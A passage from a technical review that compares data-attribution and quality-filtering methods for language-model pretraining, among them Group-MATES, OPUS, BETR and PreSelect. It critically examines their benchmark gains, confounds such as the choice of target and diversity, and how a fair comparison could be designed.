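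In the example, A and B would land in the same cluster. After picking A, Group-MATES would lower B's score to about −0.02 and then choose C or a text from another cluster. Its predictions matched the measured relationships well for cancelling pairs but missed many of the strongest amplifying ones, so in practice it mostly avoids redundancy rather than finding texts that amplify each other.

### Results on DCLM's filtered text

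The experiments follow DCLM's rules except for the amount of training data. DCLM's smallest scale trains a 412-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. Group-MATES uses four times as many tokens to get more stable results, so this scale is called 400M-4x. The data pool had already passed DCLM's rule-based filters, deduplication and classifier, so even random selection draws from well-filtered text. The table gives Core scores.

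| Selection from DCLM's filtered text | 400M-4x | 1B-1x |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Quad | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

Quad estimates influence for whole clusters of text, then balances drawing from clusters that have already helped against trying new ones. At 1B-1x, neither Quad nor FineWeb-Edu's classifier did better than random selection. Group-MATES gained 2.2 points at the smaller scale and 1.2 at the larger one. On unfiltered C4, in the same set-up as the main MATES test, Group-MATES averaged 47.9%, compared with 47.5% for MATES and 46.4% for random selection.

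The scores in the table come from an early version of the paper, in which the relative gains over random selection are 10.1% and 4.2%. In the published version, Yu and colleagues report gains of 3.5% to 9.4% across three scales, the third being 3B-1x. The earlier 10.1% is above that range, so at least one score changed before publication. A gain of 3.5% over the 1B-1x baseline would be about one point of Core. They also report that Group-MATES needed up to 1.75 times fewer tokens to reach the same performance.

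At 400M-4x, removing only the relationship term lowered the score from 23.5 to 22.7. Taking account of interactions therefore produced 0.8 of the 2.2-point improvement, and single influences produced about 1.4.

These gains are all small enough for a few test questions to matter. At 1B-1x, the Group-MATES model correctly answered 12 more of the 273 questions in Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, than the model trained on randomly selected text. It also got two more of the 100 questions right in COPA, a test about causes and effects, and solved one more of 32 copying puzzles. Those 15 answers account for 0.7 of the 1.2-point gain, because Core weights every test equally, however few questions it has. On HellaSwag, which has thousands of questions, the two models were level. Li and colleagues treated a difference of 1.0 at this scale as within the range of chance, so a 1.2-point gain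 from single runs is suggestive at best. A real gain is more likely because MATES and Group-MATES both beat random selection at both scales.

The measured gain also depends on which tests are counted. The researchers left CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, out of the Core score because its results are erratic. In DCLM's experiments, a 412-million-parameter model far outscored one more than three times its size on this test. At 400M-4x, the random-selection model scored 37.8% on CommonsenseQA and the Group-MATES model 20.5%, about what guessing would give. Counting the test would cut Group-MATES's gain at that scale from 2.2 points to about 1.1. At 1B-1x, it would raise the gain slightly, to about 1.3.

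FineWeb-Edu's classifier fell below random selection at 1B-1x because of a single test, BoolQ. The right answer to about 62% of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions is "yes", so Core treats 62% as the score for guessing, which magnifies every difference on the test. The model trained on the classifier's selection scored 51% and the one trained on randomly selected data scored 62%, and that gap alone lowered the classifier's Core score by 1.3 points. Over the other 21 tests, the classifier beat random selection by about 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for Group-MATES. The Group-MATES paper suggests that a simple preference for educational text overfits once the data is already well curated. The scores support only the weaker conclusion that a second classifier made the model better at factual questions and worse at BoolQ.

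To estimate how much a perfect account of interactions between texts could add, the researchers measured group influence directly, repeatedly adding the text that helped most given the texts already chosen. This was practical only for the last 100 steps of a training run, where they selected a fifth of the candidates. The model's gain nearly doubled. If the same held for a full run at 1B-1x, the ceiling would be around 2.4 points of Core. The true ceiling could be much higher or lower, because a hundred steps is a weak basis for that projection and picking texts one after another does not always find the best group.

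### The two increments side by side

Both the classifier and Group-MATES have results at 1B-1x, so one can compare what each added to the steps before it.

| What was added | Starting from | Core before | Core after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | Rules and deduplication | 27.5 | 30.2 | 2.7 |
| Group-MATES | DCLM's filtered text | 29.5 | 30.7 | 1.2 |

In another DCLM table, the classifier's gain is 6.0 points. Depending on which figure one uses, attribution added between a fifth and a half as much as the classifier did.

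The two rows come from separate experiments whose scores are not directly comparable, so only the gain within each row is informative. At this scale, DCLM reports scores of 30.2 to 31.7 for its filtered text, while Group-MATES reports 29.5 for a random sample of that text. Group-MATES reaches 30.7 with attribution, which is above its own baseline but within the range DCLM reports without attribution. The different treatment of CommonsenseQA accounts for roughly 0.6 points of the discrepancy, and differences in code and chance may explain the rest.

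Another problem is that the classifier ran first and may have removed bad text that attribution would also have caught, so the table doesn't show which method would do better alone. Finding out would require training four models on different selections from the same pool: one chosen at random, one by the classifier, one by attribution and one by a combination of the two methods.

The comparison suggests that adding the best published attribution method to DCLM's filter would raise Core by on the order of one point at this scale, a smaller gain than the filter gave.

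### OPUS: influence in the optimizer's own terms

*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution with filters on the same pool. It also corrected a mismatch in earlier gradient methods, which score a text by how well its gradient aligns with the target's, as if training moved the parameters straight along the gradient. Modern training programs instead use an optimizer, a rule that rescales or rotates the gradient before changing the parameters.

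AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical recent size. Muon, a newer one, treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole and evens out how far the update moves in different directions.

Rescaling gradients can reverse the ranking of two texts. Suppose a model has two parameters and the target gradient is (1, 1). Text X has the gradient (5, 0) and text Y has (0, 1), so their inner products with the target gradient are 5 and 1, and X looks better. If the gradient's first entry has recently been about 10 in size and its second about 0.5, AdamW would rescale X's gradient to (0.5, 0) and Y's to (0, 2). The scores become 0.5 and 2, so Y is the better choice.

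OPUS scores each text z as

U(z) ≈ η ⟨u(z), g⟩ − η² ⟨u(z), Σ u(j)⟩,

where η is the learning rate, u(z) is the text's gradient after the optimizer's rescaling, g is the target gradient, and the sum runs over the texts j already picked for this training step. The first term rewards texts that lower the target loss. The second is the interaction term from before, with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix. That replacement assumes the loss curves equally in every direction, which is certainly false but removes the need to compute the Hessian. A near-copy of a text already in the batch gets a large penalty, so OPUS would tend to pass over B after picking A.

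OPUS selects data at every training step. For the GPT-2 models in the main experiments, it scores 32 sequences of text at a time and, like MATES, draws from them at random, favouring those with high scores. With the largest model and Muon, this method gave an average of 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for always taking the highest-scoring sequences. The target set is the pages in the pool that most resemble the benchmarks' validation questions, about 30 million tokens in all.

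GPT-2 Large trained on sequences of 24,576 tokens, but OPUS scored each one using only 512 of those tokens, or about 2%. For GPT-2 XL the share was 8%. Most of the text therefore had no effect on whether OPUS selected it, which should have limited the possible gain.

### OPUS against the filters

The candidate pool was 3 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which had been filtered by rules and deduplicated but not filtered by a classifier. Wang and colleagues trained two old designs, GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters and GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion, on 30 billion tokens each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ten benchmarks for three of the four combinations of model and optimizer.

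| Selection from FineWeb | Large, AdamW | Large, Muon | XL, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.29 | 39.72 | 40.36 |
| DSIR | 39.60 | 39.54 | 39.97 |
| QuRating | 40.11 | 40.20 | 38.71 |
| DCLM's classifier | 39.77 | 39.90 | 39.45 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 40.24 | 39.87 | 40.43 |
| UltraFineWeb's classifier | 40.38 | 40.15 | 39.60 |
| GREATS | 39.67 | 39.41 | 39.25 |
| OPUS | 41.43 | 40.25 | 41.01 |

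UltraFineWeb's classifier comes from a later project that refined FineWeb. GREATS, a gradient method from 2024, also picks texts at every training step but does not account for the optimizer.

OPUS had the highest average in each comparison. With AdamW, it beat the best filter by 1.05 points on the Large model and 0.58 on the XL. With Muon on the Large model, its lead over QuRating was a negligible 0.05 points. GREATS did worse than random selection in two of these three comparisons, and again with GPT-2 XL and Muon. Estimating influence therefore does not guarantee a gain over random selection, let alone over a filter.

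OPUS's most impressive result on FineWeb was with GPT-2 XL trained with Muon, where it averaged 41.75% across ten benchmarks, compared with 40.29% for random selection and 40.74% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Most of that lead comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which here has 104 questions with two possible answers each. OPUS's model got 50 right, slightly fewer than the 52 expected from guessing. Nearly every other model in the paper scored exactly 36.54% or 38.46%, which is 38 or 40 right, and this uniformity suggests they gave the same answer to almost every question. On the other nine benchmarks, OPUS averaged 41.05%, FineWeb-Edu's classifier 41.00% and random selection 40.71%.

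WSC also changes which version of OPUS scores higher. When Wang and colleagues replaced the benchmark-like target set with a standard one, the average fell from 41.75% to 41.03%. Over the nine benchmarks other than WSC, the version with the standard target averaged higher, at 41.4%.

The filters did surprisingly badly in these experiments. DCLM's classifier beat random selection by 0.5 and 0.2 points in two columns of the table and trailed it by 0.9 in the third, although it gave clear gains in DCLM's own tests. The filters may have selected too narrow a range of text, since each kept only 1%, presumably the top-scoring 1%, to fill 30 billion tokens from a pool of 3 trillion. The benchmarks may also be a reason, because models of this size scored close to chance on at least three of the ten, so real differences between datasets would barely change the average.

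Wang and colleagues also tested OPUS on text that a classifier had already filtered. They split FineWeb-Edu into pages that its classifier had rated 3 and pages it had rated 4 or 5. They trained all the models in this test with the Muon optimizer.

| FineWeb-Edu pool and model | Random | DCLM's classifier | OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings 4 and 5, Large | 41.28 | 41.22 | 42.04 |
| Ratings 4 and 5, XL | 41.92 | 42.24 | 42.42 |
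| Rating 3, Large | 41.17 | not tested | 41.72 |
| Rating 3, XL | 41.81 | not tested | 44.99 |

On the pages rated 4 and 5, OPUS scored 0.8 and 0.5 points higher than random selection, and 0.8 and 0.2 points higher than DCLM's classifier. For the XL model, it scored 0.15 points higher than a very simple method, picking the sequences that the model predicted worst, which gave 42.27%.

The gain in the last row is an outlier, and WSC again accounts for about half of it. OPUS's model got 57 of the 104 WSC questions right, while the model trained on randomly selected data got 38. Without WSC, OPUS still gained 1.5 points over random selection from the same pool, its clearest advantage on filtered text. OPUS had lower-rated pages than the competing methods, which Wang and colleagues present as a handicap. But random selection did equally well from either pool, so the lower-rated pages were hardly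 a disadvantage on these benchmarks.

OPUS did consistently well on held-out text loss, which is less erratic than benchmark accuracy because every token contributes to it. The team measured how well the models predicted 1,000 documents in each of ten subject areas. (The paper labels the results as perplexities, but numbers this low look like average losses.) With FineWeb as the pool, the XL model trained on OPUS's selection averaged 3.26, against 3.30 for the best filter and 3.37 for random selection. With FineWeb-Edu as the pool, OPUS averaged 3.45, random selection 3.60 and DCLM's classifier 3.73.

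Those results support the idea that OPUS selects useful text without narrowing the range of subjects. They are a less fair test of the classifiers, because the classifiers are designed to discard ordinary web text.

The paper's headline figure, an eightfold reduction in compute for GPT-2 XL on FineWeb, should be treated as cautiously as other multipliers taken from flat curves. With Muon, doubling the training data from 30 billion to 60 billion randomly selected tokens raised the average score by only 1.0 point, from 40.29% to 41.29%. At that rate, the 1.15 points that OPUS gained from WSC would alone equal a compute multiplier of more than 2.

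### OPUS on a larger model

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished general pretraining, on SciencePedia, a collection of scientific text. They selected data from a pool of 3 billion tokens and trained for up to 1.5 billion. They tested the model on OlympicArena, which uses olympiad-style problems, and SciAssess, which covers biology, chemistry, materials and medicine.

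A model trained on 0.5 billion tokens selected by OPUS did better than one trained on all 3 billion, so Wang and colleagues claim a sixfold gain in data efficiency. The results for OPUS and a filter were closer. OPUS had the highest average on SciAssess, with its largest gains in materials and medicine and a tie with the best alternative in chemistry. On OlympicArena, they describe it as competitive with DCLM's classifier and sometimes better.

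This is weak evidence about filtering in general pretraining. DCLM's classifier was trained to recognise clear explanations on the open web, and a scientific collection may contain little text worth removing by that standard. A model already trained on vast amounts of text may also gain little from each additional token, so a sixfold difference in data may make only a small difference in ability. The experiment does show that OPUS can work on a model several times larger than those in the other attribution tests.

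### DATE-LM's comparison

Developers of a new method usually tune it more carefully than its competitors. *DATE-LM* reduces that problem by giving every method the same pool, target set and sampling procedure. It is not fully independent, because one of its senior authors, Chenyan Xiong, also helped develop MATES and Group-MATES. That would be a reason to doubt results that favoured MATES, but these did not particularly favour it.

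The pretraining test starts with a 1-billion-parameter model already trained for 10,000 or 30,000 steps. Each method selects 100,000 examples from FineWeb, using LAMBADA as the target set, and the model trains on them for a final 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy (%) on seven benchmarks.

| Selection method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 |
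| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 |
| Grad-Sim | 47.56 | 50.26 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 |

BM25 is a standard search-engine formula that matches words. Representation similarity compares the vectors a model computes for the pool's texts with those it computes for the target's. MATES and the classifier tied at the earlier stage, but at the later stage the classifier led every other method by at least 0.37 points and MATES was the weakest of the five. BM25, which needs no neural network, matched Grad-Sim at the later stage.

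The gaps between methods are too small to rank them. Even the lead over random selection is somewhat inflated, because the table reports each method's best result from up to four sampling temperatures, while random selection has no temperature to tune. If chance alone moves a score by about 0.3 points, the best result from four equally good temperatures will be about 0.3 points too high on average. Most of the gains at the later stage are only slightly larger than that. At badly chosen temperatures, attribution sometimes did worse than random selection.

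DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* average nine benchmarks instead of seven, which changes the order. At the earlier stage, representation similarity is first with 46.0%, and the classifier and MATES both have 45.8%. At the later stage, the classifier is again first with 48.0%, followed by Grad-Sim with 47.9%. MATES has 47.6% and random selection 47.5%.

*DATE-LM* points out that two hundred steps may be too short to show the full value of methods that adapt to the model. The full-length runs on DCLM's filtered text partly test this, because they include the same classifier and MATES. At 1B-1x, MATES beat the classifier by 1.0 point on Core, but that lead again depends on BoolQ. Across the other 21 tests, the classifier was about 0.3 points ahead.

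## Whether the gain comes from attribution or from the choice of target

Attribution methods select data to improve a model on a named target set, while most quality filters have no explicit target. Some of attribution's gains may therefore come from having a target rather than from estimating influence. Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) selects documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and does not use attribution, yet it matched DCLM's classifier with about 55% of the compute. But it did worse than the classifier on benchmarks it had not targeted. The few experiments that gave attribution and similarity methods the same target have conflicting results on how much influence scores add.

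### Four possible sources of a gain

Four differences could explain why an attribution method beats a quality filter. The first is the target set, which determines which abilities the selection favours. The second is the scoring signal, which is the evidence that a document will help with the target, such as shared words, similar meaning or estimated influence. The third is adaptation, which means updating the scores as the model learns. The fourth is diversity, which comes from any step that limits how many similar documents are selected.

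| Method | Target set | Scoring signal | Adaptation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | None named | Resemblance to instructions and explanations | None | No special step |
| BETR | Benchmark questions | Similar meaning | None | A separate ranking for each question |
| DsDm | SQuAD, Jeopardy, LAMBADA | Influence | None | Some randomness |
| MATES | LAMBADA | Influence | Every 10,000 steps | Some randomness |
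| OPUS | Pages resembling benchmark questions | Influence | Every step | Some randomness, penalty for near-copies |

Diversity alone can change results by as much as a method's whole lead. When OPUS always took the highest-scoring texts instead of drawing partly at random, its average fell slightly below that of FineWeb-Edu's classifier. OPUS's lead over the classifier may therefore have come from the random draw, although one erratic test also affects these averages.

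Researchers often add a diversity step to their own method but not to its competitors, so *DATE-LM* uses the same random sampling for every method to separate the effect of diversity from that of the score. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) similarly separates how a fine-tuning selection method represents examples from how it picks among them. Different signals sometimes select many of the same examples. In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025), each method kept 30% of the examples. On one dataset, the gradient-based and loss-based selections shared 75% of their examples, whereas two random selections would share 30%.

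### How BETR works

BETR starts with more than 14,000 training questions, with an equal number from each benchmark. It joins each question to its answer and any accompanying explanation. An embedding model then turns each of these examples, and each of 10 million documents sampled from the pool, into a vector.

Each benchmark example then ranks all 10 million documents by how close their vectors are to its own. If rᵢ(d) is the rank that example i gives document d, the document's score is its best rank from any example:

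score(d) = min rᵢ(d), taken over all examples i.

A lower score is better. A page about why metal feels colder than wood might rank 40th for one physics question and in the millions for everything else, and it would still score better than a page that ranks 5,000th for every question. To reach the top tenth, a document had to rank in roughly the top 200 for at least one example. Even these documents were only moderately similar to the questions (the typical cosine similarity was about 0.5), so BETR was not simply finding copies of the benchmarks.

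Ranking the whole pool this way would take too much compute, so the last step is to train a fastText classifier to tell the best-ranked 10% of the sample from the rest. The classifier scores every document in the pool, and the developer keeps the top-scoring 10% of tokens.

BETR works much better when it uses the best rank. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested variants of BETR by training 6.7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens and averaging their accuracy on ten benchmarks. The best-rank rule gave 62.2%, while rewarding documents for being fairly close to many examples gave 58.2%. Most choices of embedding model made little difference.

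### How much BETR gained

On DCLM's pool, BETR has a compute multiplier of 4.7 over no filter and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline, the text that DCLM's classifier selects. Together these imply a multiplier of about 2.6 for the classifier over no filter. Both BETR multipliers come from a study of more than 500 models on 11 datasets, in which the "unfiltered" text had passed RefinedWeb's rules. The paper's abstract gives BETR's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline as 2.1, probably an average of the 1.8 on DCLM's pool and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC.

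Leaked test questions don't explain the gain. BETR's accuracy was 62.3% when it selected text using the benchmarks' training questions and 62.4% when it used the test questions. Removing passages that overlapped with the tests lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. BETR finds text that helps with a kind of question, and it makes little difference which questions of that kind it uses.

The researchers also ran a version of BETR that targeted 39 benchmarks outside the ten used for the compute multipliers. The table shows the multipliers for both versions and for DCLM's classifier, relative to no filter on DCLM's pool, for all ten benchmarks and for three of them.

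| Selection | All ten | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 2.6 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| BETR, aimed at 39 others | 3.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| BETR, aimed at these ten | 4.7 | 17.9 | 3.1 | 9.7 |

When BETR targeted benchmarks other than the ten used for testing, its multiplier over DCLM's classifier was about 1.2. Targeting the ten test benchmarks multiplied that by a further 1.5, so most of BETR's advantage on this pool came from targeting the benchmarks it was tested on. On Nemotron-CC, both factors were roughly 1.6.

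PIQA, the test of everyday physical reasoning, is the extreme case. BETR reached a compute multiplier of almost 10 when PIQA was one of its targets. When the targets were the other 39 benchmarks, BETR needed twice as much compute as training on unfiltered data to do equally well on PIQA.

Another experiment kept BETR's method fixed and replaced the benchmark questions with other kinds of text. The table gives average accuracy on the ten benchmarks.

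| BETR's target | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| Scientific papers | 52.6 |
| Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| No selection | 56.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 60.2 |
| Generated mathematics exercises | 60.4 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |
| The ten test benchmarks | 62.3 |

Changing only the target moved the result by ten points. DCLM's classifier, which uses OpenHermes and ELI5 as its positive examples, scored 61.0% at this scale. BETR's more elaborate ranking did slightly worse with the same examples. BETR's lead over DCLM's classifier therefore seems to depend on using benchmark questions as the target, though BETR's ranking method also makes those questions more useful.

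### What happened on other benchmarks

The researchers then trained 6.7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as in the previous table, and tested them on all 49 benchmarks. The table gives average scores.

| Pool and selection | Ten main benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's pool, no filter | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM's pool, DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
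| DCLM's pool, BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's pool, BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Nemotron-CC, no filter | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, DCLM's classifier | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR aimed at the 39 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR aimed at the ten | 67.5 | 48.5 |

On DCLM's pool, BETR gained 3.2 points on the ten benchmarks used as its target and nothing on the other 39. DCLM's classifier gained 1.5 points on the ten and 2.1 on the others. On symbolic problem solving, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, BETR's model scored 20.8, below the 22.5 of the model trained without a filter. On Nemotron-CC, BETR did gain 3.5 points on the other 39 benchmarks, but DCLM's classifier gained 5.4.

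This is a form of overfitting to benchmarks, even though the models never trained on the test questions and the ten benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense and language. The paper relates it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Goodhart's law may also affect quality filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) mentions an earlier study whose author suspected that this was why aggressive filtering lowered performance.

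DCLM's classifier also has a target of a kind, because its developers tried several sets of positive examples and kept the set that did best on their benchmarks. That means it isn't a neutral comparison. The 39 benchmarks come from DCLM's own test suites, so the classifier may have an advantage on them that it wouldn't have on entirely new tasks. This could also help explain why BETR did hardly better than the classifier on the 39 benchmarks, even when BETR was aimed at exactly those.

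A broad target seems to be the best protection. As BETR targeted more benchmarks, accuracy on the ten it did not target stayed flat from one to five targets, then rose steadily up to 39 targets.

### What this means for attribution results

If an attribution method selects data for a target that resembles its tests, its score reflects both the attribution and the choice of target. DsDm gained most in the two categories closest to its targets, and the target for OPUS is a set of pages that resemble the benchmarks' questions. Group-MATES uses FLAN, which includes material from several of the benchmarks in the Core score, such as BoolQ and COPA. The gains can still be real, but a filter with no named target is a poor control because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of attribution from the effect of choosing a target.

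DsDm's multiplier of 2 over random selection is also not enough by itself to show that the gain came from estimating influence. BETR reached a larger multiplier over no filter, even when it targeted benchmarks other than the ones it was tested on, though the pools and tests differ too much to rank the two methods.

MATES and BLISS are less open to this objection because they use LAMBADA as their target and test on other benchmarks. A BETR result suggests that influence may be the better signal for such a narrow target. When BETR targeted only LAMBADA, average accuracy on the ten benchmarks was 52.1%, about four points below no selection and the worst result of any single target. MATES gained about one point over random selection with the same target. However, MATES used smaller models and kept more of its pool, 20% rather than 10%, which could also have kept its selection from being too narrow.

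*DATE-LM* provides a more direct comparison, because all its targeted methods selected data for the same target, LAMBADA. Their average accuracies differed by less than 0.3 points, whether they compared words, meaning or gradients, or predicted influence. Any advantage from influence was therefore too small to detect, at least over 200 training steps, which is too short a run for adaptation to help much.

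The clearest result in favour of influence as a signal comes from a fine-tuning experiment. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compared ways of choosing examples from a single pool for OLMo2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers rewrote the chosen examples, retrained the model and measured how much its behaviour changed. Examples chosen by EK-FAC influence had the strongest and longest-lasting effect. Those chosen by gradient similarity, loss or the model's internal representations had less effect, although internal representations did better early in training in one test. Influence scores seem to contain information that simpler signals lack, but the experiment didn't measure capability, so it doesn't show that selecting pretraining data with these scores produces a more capable model.

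### Why similarity worked for BETR but not for DsDm's baselines

In the DsDm paper, a classifier and DSIR were given the same targets as DsDm, and neither beat random selection. BETR also selects by similarity to the target, but it beat both random selection and a strong filter. The results differ partly because BETR measures similarity differently.

The BETR researchers tested the simpler approach of training a fastText classifier directly to separate benchmark questions from web pages. A model trained on the pages it selected averaged 59.7%, compared with 62.3% for BETR and 56.0% for no selection. The classifier separated the two kinds of text with 99.5% accuracy, probably because questions with short answers look different from ordinary pages. It could do this from format alone, without learning which subjects or explanations matter.

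BETR's classifier has to separate web pages that are close to a benchmark question from other web pages, so format helps much less. The classifier is right only 75.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that this harder task makes it learn more useful features. But higher accuracy didn't always lead to better data. Larger classifiers built on language models separated the pages more accurately than fastText but selected no better data.

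Averaging the target also loses information. When the researchers replaced the separate vectors of the benchmark questions with a single average, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.3%. Both of DsDm's baselines do something roughly similar, since the classifier learns one set of weights for the whole target set and DSIR matches the set's overall word patterns. Either method can therefore fail to select a page that would help with one physics question.

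The baselines also compare wording rather than meaning. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that short word sequences fail to capture how instructions define a task. The baselines did match DsDm on LAMBADA, the one target without instructions. Embeddings may avoid some of that problem. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested a range of embedding models by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the Pile, and found all of them useful for choosing data. Just averaging a text's token vectors worked surprisingly well.

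These differences don't fully explain why the results disagree, because even the naive classifier beat no selection by 3.7 points. The choice of tests probably accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. BETR measured that gain on the benchmarks the classifier targeted, while DsDm's general experiment used 15 benchmarks outside the target set. DsDm also used only three targets, and BETR's results on non-target benchmarks didn't improve until it used more than five targets.

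DsDm's control therefore shows that influence beat two weak ways of using the same target. Testing whether influence adds anything to a good measure of similarity would require comparing it with BETR's ranking, which would be harder to beat.

### PreSelect: using existing models as evidence

PreSelect, introduced in *Predictive Data Selection*, is a method for finding useful documents without training any large models. Its hypothesis is that a document teaches an ability if models with more of that ability predict the document better. For instance, stronger models should have a lower loss than weaker ones on a page of clear mathematics, while their ranking by loss may be close to chance on a page of random product codes.

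The researchers took six Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and ordered them by their average score on 12 benchmarks, from weakest to strongest. Write Cᵢ for model i's loss per character on a document. The document's predictive strength is

S = (1/15) Σ 1[Cᵢ > Cⱼ], summed over all pairs with i < j,

where 1[Cᵢ > Cⱼ] equals 1 if the weaker model has the higher loss and 0 otherwise. Six models form 15 pairs. If the losses agree with the benchmark order in 13 of them, the document scores 13/15, or about 0.87.

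PreSelect computed this score for 900,000 documents, 300 from each of the 3,000 most common websites in the pool. The roughly 200,000 highest-scoring documents became positive examples for a fastText classifier, and the roughly 200,000 lowest-scoring became negative examples. The classifier then selected 10% of the pool. DCLM's filter is also a fastText classifier, but it was trained on different examples.

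The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The pool is DCLM's version of RefinedWeb.

| Model and training tokens | Random | DCLM's classifier | PreSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, 8 billion | 24.2 | 25.7 | 27.0 |
| 1 billion parameters, 30 billion | 28.1 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| 3 billion parameters, 100 billion | 34.7 | 37.8 | 39.5 |

PreSelect beat DCLM's classifier at every size. Results on the seven benchmarks may overstate its advantage somewhat, because its gain over random selection with the 1-billion-parameter model was 5.3 points on these and 3.1 on the full set of 15. The paper also reports a tenfold reduction in compute. A model trained on 300 billion randomly selected tokens scored 31.3%, less than PreSelect's model reached with 30 billion.

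PreSelect did better than MATES on C4 as well. On eight of MATES's nine benchmarks, it averaged 44.9% against 44.0% for MATES with a 410-million-parameter model, and 46.8% against 45.8% with a 1-billion-parameter model. About two thirds of this lead came from ARC-Easy, where PreSelect was more than five points ahead. The PreSelect paper copied its MATES scores from the MATES paper, so differences in code could have affected the comparison. The results still suggest that a method can match MATES without measuring influence or updating its scores during training.

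PreSelect uses its benchmarks only to rank six models. Many broad sets of tests would probably rank them in nearly the same order, so PreSelect's target is less specific than BETR's. But PreSelect still has a target, so its gains don't show what a method without one could achieve.

Predictive strength can also be misleading, because it is a correlation rather than an estimate of the effect of training on a document. "COVID-19", "coronavirus" and "2020" are among the words that most lower a document's score in PreSelect's classifier, possibly because the Llama 2 models were trained on more recent text than the Llama 1 models. A weak Llama 2 model might then predict a page about the pandemic better than a stronger Llama 1 model, which would lower the page's score however useful it was.

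### InfCLIP: approximating influence from similarity

InfCLIP (Ki and Chung, 2026) approximates influence more directly, but for CLIP models, which match images with captions. These models turn each image and each caption into a vector and learn to make the vectors of a matching pair similar.

Ki and Chung start from the inner product of two gradients, as many attribution methods do. One gradient belongs to a training pair i and the other to a target pair t. They then replace the parts that would require computing gradients with similarities between vectors that an existing CLIP model has already produced. The result has four terms, one of which is proportional to

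pᵢ pₜ (fᵢ · fₜ)(ḡᵢ · ḡₜ).

Here pᵢ is the probability the existing model gives to the correct caption for image i, and fᵢ is the image's vector. The vector ḡᵢ is the caption's vector minus the average caption vector the model expects for that image. The terms with t are the same quantities for the target pair.

A pair therefore scores high only if its caption fits the image, the pair resembles the target, and the caption differs from what the model would expect. Thousands of dog photographs with the caption "dog" would score low on the last condition. Earlier methods measured these properties separately and combined them with hand-made rules, while InfCLIP derives the combination from an approximation to influence.

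The scores match those from slower attribution methods fairly well, especially for the highest-scoring pairs. Scoring a collection of about 3 million pairs takes less than a minute once the vectors are available. Models trained on the best 30–40% of that collection did better than models trained on all of it for the same number of steps.

Ki and Chung also removed the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retrained. Accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, fell from 16.4% to 9.2%. Removing a random 10% lowered it only to 15.0%, and removing the pairs with the best-fitting captions lowered it to 14.9%. However, InfCLIP's target was also ImageNet and the other two methods had no target, so much of the difference could come from removing pictures that resemble ImageNet's.

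Their main comparison handles this better, because several competing methods also used ImageNet as the target. InfCLIP beat them across a range of selection sizes, with results averaged over three training runs. This is evidence that, at least for image models, an influence-based score can use the same target better than simple similarity does. It doesn't settle the question for language models, where there are no image-caption pairs to check against each other.

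### An experiment that would isolate attribution

Separating the effect of influence from that of aim takes at least four selections from the same pool:

| Target | Similarity score | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| General text | A | B |
| Named tasks | C | D |

C and A both use similarity but have different targets, so the difference between their results measures the effect of the target. D and C have the same target, but D uses influence instead of similarity, so the difference between their results measures what influence adds. Comparing an attribution method with DCLM's classifier compares D with something close to A, so the difference combines both effects. DataRater, which estimates how much a text helps a model predict the rest of its dataset, is an example of B.

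All four selections should use the same model, number of documents and rule for random sampling. C should use BETR's ranking, or an equally strong one, rather than a classifier that learns to recognise the format of quiz questions. Researchers could measure the effect of adaptation by running D once with fixed scores and once with scores updated during training. Running C and D without random sampling would show how much of each gain depends on diversity.

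Each method should also get the same total compute. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that this total must include every step of the search for useful data. A competing method that needs less compute for selection could then use the remainder to train on more tokens or try other data mixtures. *DATE-LM* comes closest to the experiment described here, but it doesn't equalise compute. It estimates that Grad-Sim used 11 times as much compute as random selection, and MATES 1.13 times as much.

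Matlin and colleagues also want the tests to have different formats from the tasks that guided the selection. BETR's results support this, since they show that a method can gain three points on its own targets and nothing elsewhere. Matlin and colleagues state in advance that their case for attribution would be refuted if selection rules derived from attribution failed to beat perplexity or classifier filters on new text at equal total compute.

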